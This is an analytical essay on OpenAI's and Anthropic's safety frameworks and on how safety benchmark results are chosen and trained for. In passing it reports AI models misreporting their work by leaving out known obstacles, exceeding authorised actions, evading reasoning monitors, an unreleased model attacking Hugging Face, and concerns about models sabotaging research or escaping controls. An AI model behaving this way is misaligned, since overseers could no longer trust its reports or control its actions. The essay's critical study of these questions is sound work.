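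In November 2026 OpenAI described a fuller process, with separate stages for research, internal use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI now tests a model's alignment before employees use it outside an isolated environment, which partly meets the institute's recommendation on internal use. But the Safety Advisory Group "may" check the decision at each stage and is still not required to.

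### Launch pressure

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the framework's tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date its leaders had already set. Staff received invitations to a launch celebration before the testing was finished. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It published GPT-4o's system card, with the ratings, in August, almost three months after the public began using the model.

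The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside evaluators only days to test its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI said that automation had made testing faster and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. In version 2 of the framework, published within days of that report, OpenAI similarly argued for automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases. Automation saves time, but an automated test finds only the problems its designers thought to look for. The framework sets no minimum testing period, so OpenAI can shorten the tests without violating it.

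OpenAI's record since then is mixed. In August 2026 it warned that its next flagship model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity, then spent more than three weeks on further evaluations before settling the rating. But on September 9, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it revised the section on alignment. It explained which tests it had built after training the model, and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable. People who read the card at launch didn't have all of these important qualifications. The correction does OpenAI some credit, but it also suggests that the card needed another week of work before publication.

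### The competitor clause

Under version 2, OpenAI can adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim.

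The argument for the clause is that safeguards achieve less once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere. If criminals can get the same help from a competitor's model, OpenAI's refusal mostly inconveniences its own customers.

The clause gives OpenAI an incentive to weaken its safeguards when a competitor's are worse. Suppose OpenAI's filters block 95% of dangerous requests and a careless competitor's block 50%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective than the competitor, provided it judged that the overall risk would barely change. A third company with a similar clause could then do the same. Both would still be safer than the careless competitor, but its safeguards would have set the standard for theirs. OpenAI would also be judging the competitor's model and safeguards when a harsh judgment would save it money. The requirement to announce the change is a useful restraint,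 because outsiders could challenge the reasoning.

A second provision lets competitors' models influence an ordinary launch decision without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing anything. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for any launch, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", which includes risk from competitors' models.

Neither provision changes the capability rating. OpenAI measures High biological capability against the tools available in 2021, for example, so a model's rating doesn't fall when competitors catch up. The protections that go with a High rating could therefore weaken without anyone who looked only at the rating noticing. The institute's reviewers called such competitor-dependent conditions a "moving goalpost".

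### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first launch that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI admitted in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying it was "taking a precautionary approach".

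Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards required by its own High cybersecurity rating, and had thereby broken SB 53, California's AI safety law (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In OpenAI's view, a model needs those safeguards only if it has both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI had already given this interpretation in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card.

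The framework's text partly supports OpenAI. Its description of the risk from High cybersecurity capability refers to models that can escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". But the adjacent list of requirements includes misalignment safeguards without this condition. The section on long-range autonomy requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model rated High or Critical, but it isn't clear whether this applies to all such models or only to autonomous ones.

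The Midas Project's reading seems more natural, because readers expect a condition on a requirement to appear in the requirement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written ten months before a launch depended on the question, also treats cybersecurity as the category that triggers misalignment safeguards. However, the practical difference may be smaller than it looks, because the framework lets OpenAI meet the requirement by showing that a model lacks the ability to act autonomously. On The Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would have had to document that case as part of its safeguards, while on OpenAI's reading the requirement never applied.

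This is a watchdog's allegation, not a finding by California's authorities. The episode doesn't prove bad faith either, since people often discover that a rule is ambiguous only when they first apply it. But OpenAI published its clarification with the model that benefited from it, and although OpenAI had rated that model strictly, the clarification removed one of the rating's requirements.

A similar dispute followed the July attack on Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the campaign group founded by one of the institute's graders, told Fortune (2026) that the model seemed to meet the definition of Critical and that OpenAI should therefore have halted development. The head of the Midas Project agreed. OpenAI wrote in August that its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been High. The framework covers internal systems only if they substantially advance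 the state of the art, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, so OpenAI also has discretion over which models it rates.

### The Astra models

OpenAI's treatment of Astra is the best evidence that it will give a model an inconvenient rating. In early August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra's cybersecurity evaluation. On September 1, *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the first of its kind, based on automated benchmarks and expert assessments. OpenAI published the system card and began the release two days later.

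By then OpenAI should have had a standard for Critical safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company was still rewriting the framework, although it had expected to finish an update before any model reached that level. It had paused a significant part of its work on Astra and on cybersecurity until that work could meet tougher security requirements, and it described the safeguards for release in *Path to Astra*. This arguably satisfies the rule, which only requires OpenAI to specify a standard before it continues. But a company that writes the standard when it already has a finished model to release has a strong incentive to write one that the model can meet. OpenAI could have avoided this suspicion by publishing the standard in 2025, though it would have had to guess what the threat would be.

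In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved its next planned release, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had intended to launch in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. This is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a launch over safety, but weaker evidence that the ratings work, because a tendency to exceed instructions is not one of the three capabilities that the framework rates.

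OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, rates both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating for self-improvement. The card includes many unflattering results. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's findings that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and that the new Astra was better at evading some monitoring of its reasoning. Early tests also showed that the models were easier to trick into breaking their rules, so OpenAI adjusted their refusals.

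The Critical rating is based partly on a test that used flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine made public between June and August 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the new Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The security firm Irregular also found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems. But no model solved Irregular's 15 hardest challenges or broke into a fully protected target.

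The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, provides something close to an independent check. It spent five months building a simulated company network and asked models to obtain an administrator's encrypted password. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian summary of a Guardian report. GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, also succeeded every time, though more slowly. Earlier OpenAI models never did, which suggests that OpenAI raised the rating at about the right point. However, the definition of Critical refers to real systems, and the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and used a network with no security staff watching for intruders, so if the rating is wrong, it is probably a little too strict.

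### What a strict rating costs

Some of OpenAI's safety measures are a heavy burden. After the Hugging Face attack and the first warning about Astra, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. Its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for its most capable training runs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Customers are affected too. OpenAI admits that it tightened the default limits on its GPT-6.2 models so much that they are less useful than GPT-6 Astra, even for permitted security work.

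But some ratings burden OpenAI much more than others. The High rating for self-improvement probably added very little burden, since it requires only strong security controls, which the new Astra already needed because of its other ratings. Mowshowitz praised the company for admitting that the model had reached the level. The admission is welcome, but it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if the same honesty meant cancelling a launch. OpenAI can also reuse safeguards from one model to the next, so the first Critical rating was a harder decision than the second.

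A strict rating can also benefit OpenAI. It advertises what the model can do, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the first High cybersecurity rating himself on X. It also gives OpenAI a reason to sell its strongest capabilities through separate programmes for vetted customers, as it does for cyber defence and the life sciences. If something goes wrong later, OpenAI is in a better position for having warned of the risk than if it had called the model safe.

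OpenAI would face the hardest choice over a Critical rating for self-improvement, because it would have to halt the research that gives it its lead or produce a new standard for that research. The definition would let OpenAI delay the rating. A model qualifies if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which the framework doesn't define further, or if it speeds up progress fivefold for several months. Under the second test, OpenAI could truthfully report that a model was below Critical even after weeks of research at that speed.

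## Anthropic's safety levels: changed thresholds and judgement calls

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has revised its safety framework eight times since September 2023, five of them in 2026. It usually gave reasons, and some were good. But several revisions loosened rules that its models were getting close to. The tests for one important threshold also stopped being informative, so Anthropic relied on the opinions of its own staff.

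### Levels and thresholds

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, began as a set of if-then commitments, according to the company's announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). If a model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Each set of safeguards was called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about what such models could do.

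Since October 2024 the levels have described only the safeguards, not the models. To release a model under ASL-3, Anthropic had to "rule out" the thresholds that required stricter safeguards, by making a case that the model was far enough from having the ability each threshold described. Ruling out a threshold doesn't show that the ASL-3 safeguards work. It also covers only the abilities on Anthropic's list, so Anthropic could truthfully rule out every threshold for a model that was dangerous in a way nobody had thought to list.

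Failing to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold doesn't mean that it has. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. It could no longer argue convincingly that the model's help with weapons was too weak to matter, but it hadn't shown that the help was strong enough to be dangerous.

### The insider footnote

ASL-3 includes a security standard to stop thieves from copying a model's weights. On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed a footnote listing the attackers that the standard did not have to stop.

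The old wording excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees whom a government had recruited or coerced. The new wording excluded all state-compromised insiders, and also sophisticated insiders acting for any other reason. Anthropic therefore no longer had to protect the weights from a skilled engineer who wanted to sell them.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a reason for each of the two dangers that ASL-3 addressed. In AI research, Anthropic worried that a model would sabotage work inside the company, which could happen without anyone stealing the model. In biological and chemical weapons, it worried that large numbers of people would use a model without its safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, was more likely to lead to this than theft.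 It added that few employees would be able to steal the model.

The argument about sabotage is sound, but the one about weapons is weaker because a single thief could post the weights online and give everyone an unguarded model. Anthropic could have made both arguments on March 31, when it had last revised the policy, but it listed no change to the rules on insiders then. It did not explain what it had learned in the six weeks since.

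Preparing to activate ASL-3 probably made staff read the standard closely for the first time in a while. Anthropic may then have narrowed the rule because staff noticed it was too broad, or because the company couldn't comply with it. Anthropic didn't disclose in the changelog whether it could have met the old wording, which would have helped to settle the matter. Although the change was short and Anthropic (2026) calls it "a minor revision" on its page of policy updates, it removed a whole class of attacker.

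### The pledge to pause

The original policy's best-known promise was that Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 2.0 kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced this with promises that depend on competitors:

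| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk | To match or exceed their overall safety, and delay if necessary |
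| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out the most likely situation, in which several companies are level and one of them is careless. Anthropic has promised no delay in that case. Both of its promises to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. A model that helped amateurs make a known biological weapon wouldn't trigger either promise, although Anthropic separately plans to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 for that danger.

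Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the company had always been able to revise it. Anthropic had even warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily think Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that Anthropic could have written a conditional promise in the first place, and that moving to one now was a massive change. The commenter's argument is stronger, because a right to amend a rule doesn't make the rule conditional, and candidates deciding whether to work at Anthropic could reasonably have relied on the rule as written.

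Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, including cases the table doesn't cover. Any company has that freedom, though, and the old pledge was valuable because it limited Anthropic's freedom not to pause.

### A mixed change to the biological threshold

A single revision can make a threshold harder to reach in one respect and easier in another. In version 3.0, the higher of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons applied to a model that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support to make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. Under Anthropic's revision of May 26, 2026, the model must be able to replace scarce expertise, so that a well-resourced team could do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. But the weapon now need only be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19.

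The new threshold is stricter on harm and looser on ability. Anthropic says the new version tracks the real danger better, which is plausible, since scarce expertise is easier to reason about than "significant" help. But a model that gave an expert team substantial help without replacing a specialist could have crossed the old threshold and would stay below the new one. Anthropic made the change shortly before it released Fable 5 in June, so the timing again looks suspicious.

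### A staff survey in place of a test

Under Anthropic's policy at the start of 2026, a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic then had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored so well on most of the automated tests that those tests could no longer show it was below the threshold. One test measured how much faster a model could make code run. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on LessWrong, an experimental setup achieved a 427-fold speed-up. The test's threshold was 100-fold, and the system card equated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work.

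Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as the outside evaluator METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic used the survey to determine whether Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. It had included a similar survey in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, but alongside a long series of automated tests.

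The answers were less clear-cut than the conclusion that the model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh pointing out that only 11 of the 16 respondents had initially given a strong signal. The result therefore depended on how Anthropic resolved the other five answers. Following up on unclear answers is normal, but if a company goes back only to people whose answers count against the conclusion it wants, the result can only move toward that conclusion. Asking all 16 the same follow-up questions would avoid this.

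Staff also estimated that the model raised productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%, according to the system card as quoted in *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026). At least half of the estimates therefore implied that output had doubled or more. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's ruling, since a tool can double a researcher's output without being able to replace the researcher. But people who disagree this widely about a tool they use at work are unlikely to judge precisely whether it has crossed a threshold.

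The 16 also had a conflict of interest. They worked for the company that wanted to launch the model, and a finding that it had crossed the threshold would have given their employer more to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh described this as Anthropic marking its own homework and warned of groupthink and social pressure. People may also be reluctant to conclude that software could do a junior colleague's job, while researchers who are proud of a model, or afraid of it, may overrate it. An outside body could have reduced all of these pressures by running the survey anonymously.

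This ruling made little practical difference, however. Anthropic had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on February 10. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to do roughly the same. Anthropic also admitted that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Ó hÉigeartaigh did not expect the model to be dangerous. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release it under ASL-3, but he also thought its decision process was breaking down and might well give the wrong answer for a later model.

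### A new definition of automated research

Two weeks after Anthropic published that report, version 3.0 took effect without the entry-level threshold. Anthropic moved the concern about sabotage to a separate threshold, which applies to any model that staff rely on heavily and that could plausibly do serious damage. The threshold for automating research rose from doing a junior researcher's job to compressing two years of AI progress into one year. Anthropic acknowledged that it might be sensible to add an earlier or more easily measured threshold.

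Anthropic has since redefined the new threshold twice. In April 2026 it specified that progress in AI's overall capabilities had to double, and that doubling researchers' productivity wasn't enough. In July, in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it excluded cases where progress would have slowed to half its usual pace but AI kept it at that pace. AI would have doubled the rate of progress, but the model would not cross the threshold because the overall trend had not accelerated. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would still cross it.

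Anthropic says the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize". A steady trend is indeed not a runaway one, but this definition now determines when Anthropic's promises to delay apply and when it must get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, so each narrowing postpones both. The issue is already relevant, since Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks, a fact Nathan Calvin includes in his criticisms of the company in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

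### Anthropic's reasons

In explaining version 3.0, Anthropic first argues that the science of testing is too immature to establish when a model has crossed a threshold. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish.

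This account is credible. OpenAI had the same difficulty when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High without definitive evidence. But uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold does not justify weakening the commitments that apply once it has. Anthropic had earlier handled this uncertainty by applying the stricter safeguards when in doubt, which left its commitments unchanged.

Anthropic also found that it had set some thresholds too early. In 2023 it treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but a year later it decided that the level of ability it had chosen didn't justify them. Nobody could have got all of this right in 2023, and the early policy allowed for that by committing Anthropic to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. Anthropic dropped that commitment in March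 2025 as needlessly complex, and some of the vagueness it complained of in 2026 resulted from that decision.

Anthropic's strongest argument is that if one careful developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Some safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

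Anthropic's conduct later in 2026 qualifies this argument. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but it also announced measures that Anthropic was taking on its own. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed early training of its next model by six weeks. This came within two weeks of its stock market debut, and Amodei described the delays as costly.

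A leading developer can evidently tolerate a pause of weeks without its competitors' agreement. An open-ended pause until safeguards are adequate would set it back much further, so the argument against pausing alone still has force in that case. It supports a limit on how long Anthropic would wait alone, but in version 3.0 Anthropic promises to wait only if it is clearly ahead or its competitors are careful too.

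### Telling an honest revision from a convenient one

A change is least suspicious when no model is close to triggering the rule being changed. By that standard, the timing of the insider footnote looks suspicious. The timing of version 3.0 looks better, because Anthropic rewrote the pledge before it had to act on it. Karnofsky had also been pushing for the change for about a year, so it probably wasn't a reaction to Opus 4.6. But for much of that year, the public policy still contained a promise that a senior employee was trying to remove.

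Outsiders also need reasons specific enough to dispute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI assessment of twelve companies, found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. It warns that without change logs, outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening. Anthropic keeps such a log and publishes marked-up copies of several revisions. It lists no marked-up copy for version 3.0, the largest rewrite, although it explained the reasons at length in a separate post.

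In 2024 Anthropic disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it responded by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six so that staff wouldn't rush. It had also failed to design some tests to give a required safety margin, and it replaced the fixed margin with a looser requirement. Both changes may have improved the testing, but they also made the policy easier to meet. If a company relaxes each rule it breaks, its compliance record can improve even if its safety practices don't.

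It would help if someone with no stake in the launch had to approve changes to the policy. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who are supposed to represent the public interest, but doesn't need the trust's consent. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and reject Anthropic's choice of reviewer. These powers are useful, but they don't cover changes to the policy.

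Finally, a company can keep reporting results under the old standard. Anthropic does something like this for its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording and target date of each goal the company completes or meaningfully changes. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) also has a section on policy changes, including the new thresholds. A stronger check would be to rate each new model under both the old and new definitions for a year or so. If Anthropic published whether its latest model could do an entry-level researcher's job, readers could see how much difference the new threshold made.

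### Weaker pledges at the other companies

Axios reported that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers described the four companies' weakened pause pledges as "moving the goalposts". The phrase suggests bad faith, which fits some of the changes better than others.

Anthropic is the clearest case, because it had made the firmest promise and publicly replaced it. OpenAI can end its halt on Critical models by writing its own safeguard standard, and its competitor clause gives it more leeway. The Future of Life Institute asks Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding" on pausing, and says it is unclear whether anyone there can halt a release independently of the executives. The institute's recommendations for Meta include a way to audit the company's safety framework and measurable thresholds, without which a pledge to stop is weak even if the company keeps it.

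The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, judges in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also worries that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse. This is a real danger because several companies measure their risk relative to competitors. Stelling and colleagues point out that this could allow them all to weaken their standards together.

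In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All of this support was conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopping at the same time under terms everyone could verify. None of the companies offered to stop first, or defined what would start a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

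## Safety benchmarks: how tests are chosen, trained for and reported

Developers can influence their safety benchmark results, even though preset questions and scoring rules make benchmarks look harder to manipulate than a staff survey or a company's own threshold. Developers choose which benchmarks to report, can train for them, and often decide whether to publish a score after seeing it. Some safety scores also rise whenever a model becomes more capable, so a developer can report progress on safety without having done any safety work.

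### Safety scores that follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how common this last problem was. They took 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of general ability, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the results in a table with a row for each model. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. If B is the rescaled table and PC₁ the list of weights, then

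capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, scored 4.85, and a tiny version of Qwen scored -7.56.

The researchers next ran the models on safety benchmarks, reversing some scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model. For each benchmark, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' safety and capability scores. The correlation is 1 if both scores rank the models in the same order, -1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Ren and colleagues called any correlation below 0.4 low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other.

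| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising very capable AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science (also used in research on supervision) | 0.78 |
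| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from stereotypes | -0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | -0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | -0.67 |

Several benchmarks described as testing "truth" or "ethics" therefore ranked models much as a general capability test would. A developer that trained a larger model on more data could expect a better TruthfulQA score and present it as progress on honesty. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics tend to rise with capability, while scores on tests of how it behaves may not, though they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation. They describe the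 correlations for MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy as low, but the Sycophancy figure of -0.67 is a strong negative correlation, meaning that the more capable models in the sample were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Across the chat models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another, root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. A developer with a smarter but no better calibrated model could truthfully report an improved Brier score.

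The bias benchmark BBQ tests for stereotypes with ambiguous questions, and includes questions that state the answer outright as a comparison. Ren and colleagues also note that Google DeepMind reported performance on these clear questions as a safety metric, although it correlates with capability (0.77). This may not have been deliberate, since the questions do come from a bias benchmark.

The study's models ranged from very small to large, and over such a wide range, scores on almost any test that requires understanding the question will correlate with capability. The same test might still be useful to a customer choosing between two leading models of similar ability. The cut-off of 0.4 is also unreliable with only 26 models. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for Discrim-Eval's correlation runs from about -0.06 to 0.64, which includes the figure for Chatbot Arena.

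An improvement on a safety benchmark can be real even if scores on that benchmark correlate highly with general capability. If a hospital's chatbot repeats fewer medical myths because the model behind it is smarter, patients are still better off. But the developer can't claim to have made safety advance faster than capability, which is the kind of progress Ren and colleagues think safety research should aim for. They also acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that gave random scores, for example, would have a correlation near zero.

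### xAI's honesty threshold

In 2025 Ren, Dan Hendrycks and others released MASK, a benchmark that tries to separate honesty from accuracy. It first asks a model a neutral question, then pressures it to give a different answer, for example by asking it to write publicity for a company with something to hide. The model counts as lying only if it contradicts its earlier answer. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so MASK seems to avoid the problem that *Safetywashing* found in TruthfulQA.

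xAI, which Hendrycks has advised on safety, then made MASK a condition of release. Under its risk management framework of August 2025, a model had to lie in fewer than half of its answers. xAI gave no reason for choosing one half, and few employers would keep a bookkeeper on those terms. MASK is a hard test, and many leading models of early 2025 lied often on it, so the threshold mostly required xAI to be about as good as its competitors.

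xAI reported a rate of 43% for Grok 4. For Grok 4.1, released that November, it reported 49% when the model reasoned before answering and 46% when it didn't. The newer model was less honest and still passed, in one mode by a single percentage point. MASK's public set has 1,000 questions, so if xAI ran each once, the standard error on that result is √(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 1,000), or 1.6 points. A result of 49% therefore can't reliably distinguish a model that meets the threshold from one that narrowly misses it.

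A system prompt could also change the score. MASK found that models lied less when the prompt told them to be honest, so a developer close to the threshold could pass by adding a sentence to the prompt. That would be legitimate for xAI's own app, where xAI writes the prompt, but the score would mislead businesses that build on the model and write their own prompts.

### Publishing the best of many

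A developer that runs a test several times can publish only the best result. The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard of general quality that people have also used to measure alignment. A user types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for one. The arena uses millions of these votes to calculate a score for each model. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their matchups.

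*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test unreleased models under false names and publish only the score they liked. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard between January and March. The researchers found no private models from academic labs, and they suspect that the arena had told only certain companies about the option.

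Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies and had complained to the arena about how rarely users saw its models. They disclose this. Their central claim is statistical and doesn't depend on their motives.

Suppose all 27 variants are equally good, with a true score of μ, and each measured score is off by a random error that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average of the 27 scores should be close to μ. But the highest of them should be well above it. A standard approximation puts the highest at the point that exceeds a share

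(27 − 0.375) ÷ (27 + 0.25) = 97.7%

of a normal distribution, which is 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. So the expected best score is about μ + 2σ, even though no variant is better than any other.

An experiment by Singh and colleagues gives a rough estimate of σ, the standard deviation of the random error in a model's score. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling the arena, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were around 21 points. If these are 95% intervals, σ is about 11, and the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high on average. A 21-point lead gives a model only a 53% chance of winning a vote against the lower-rated model, but an extra 21 points could lift it several places where scores are close together.

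Most developers test variants that really differ. When Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, the scores were 1,097 and 1,059, a gap unlikely to be all luck. When variants differ like this, part of the gain is real, because the company has found the version that users prefer. The researchers also simulated differing variants but report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. The calculation above is a better guide to how much luck alone can add.

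The operator rejected the study, and Ion Stoica, one of the arena's founders, told TechCrunch that it contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis. The operator also argued that any company could submit more models, that one company's extra tests did not make the arena unfair to another, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public couldn't use. The last point is a fair reason to keep a test private before a launch, but not to keep the rejected variants' scores secret afterwards, when they would show how much selection lay behind the winning score. The operator would have a stronger defence if it discarded the votes from private testing and scored the released model on new ones, since luck in private testing wouldn't carry over.

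That defence also holds only if the released model is the one the arena scored. Meta's Llama 4 entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model people could download. Singh and colleagues point out that the arena did not guarantee that the two would match.

### Training for the test

Testing more variants also lets a company collect more of the arena's prompts, because a company that runs a model on its own servers receives every request that users send to that model through the arena. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

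To measure how much training on these requests helped, the researchers trained versions of a model with the same budget but different amounts of arena data. They tested the versions on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from the arena. The model won 23.5% of comparisons with no arena data and 49.9% when arena data made up 70% of the training mix. It improved little on other tasks.

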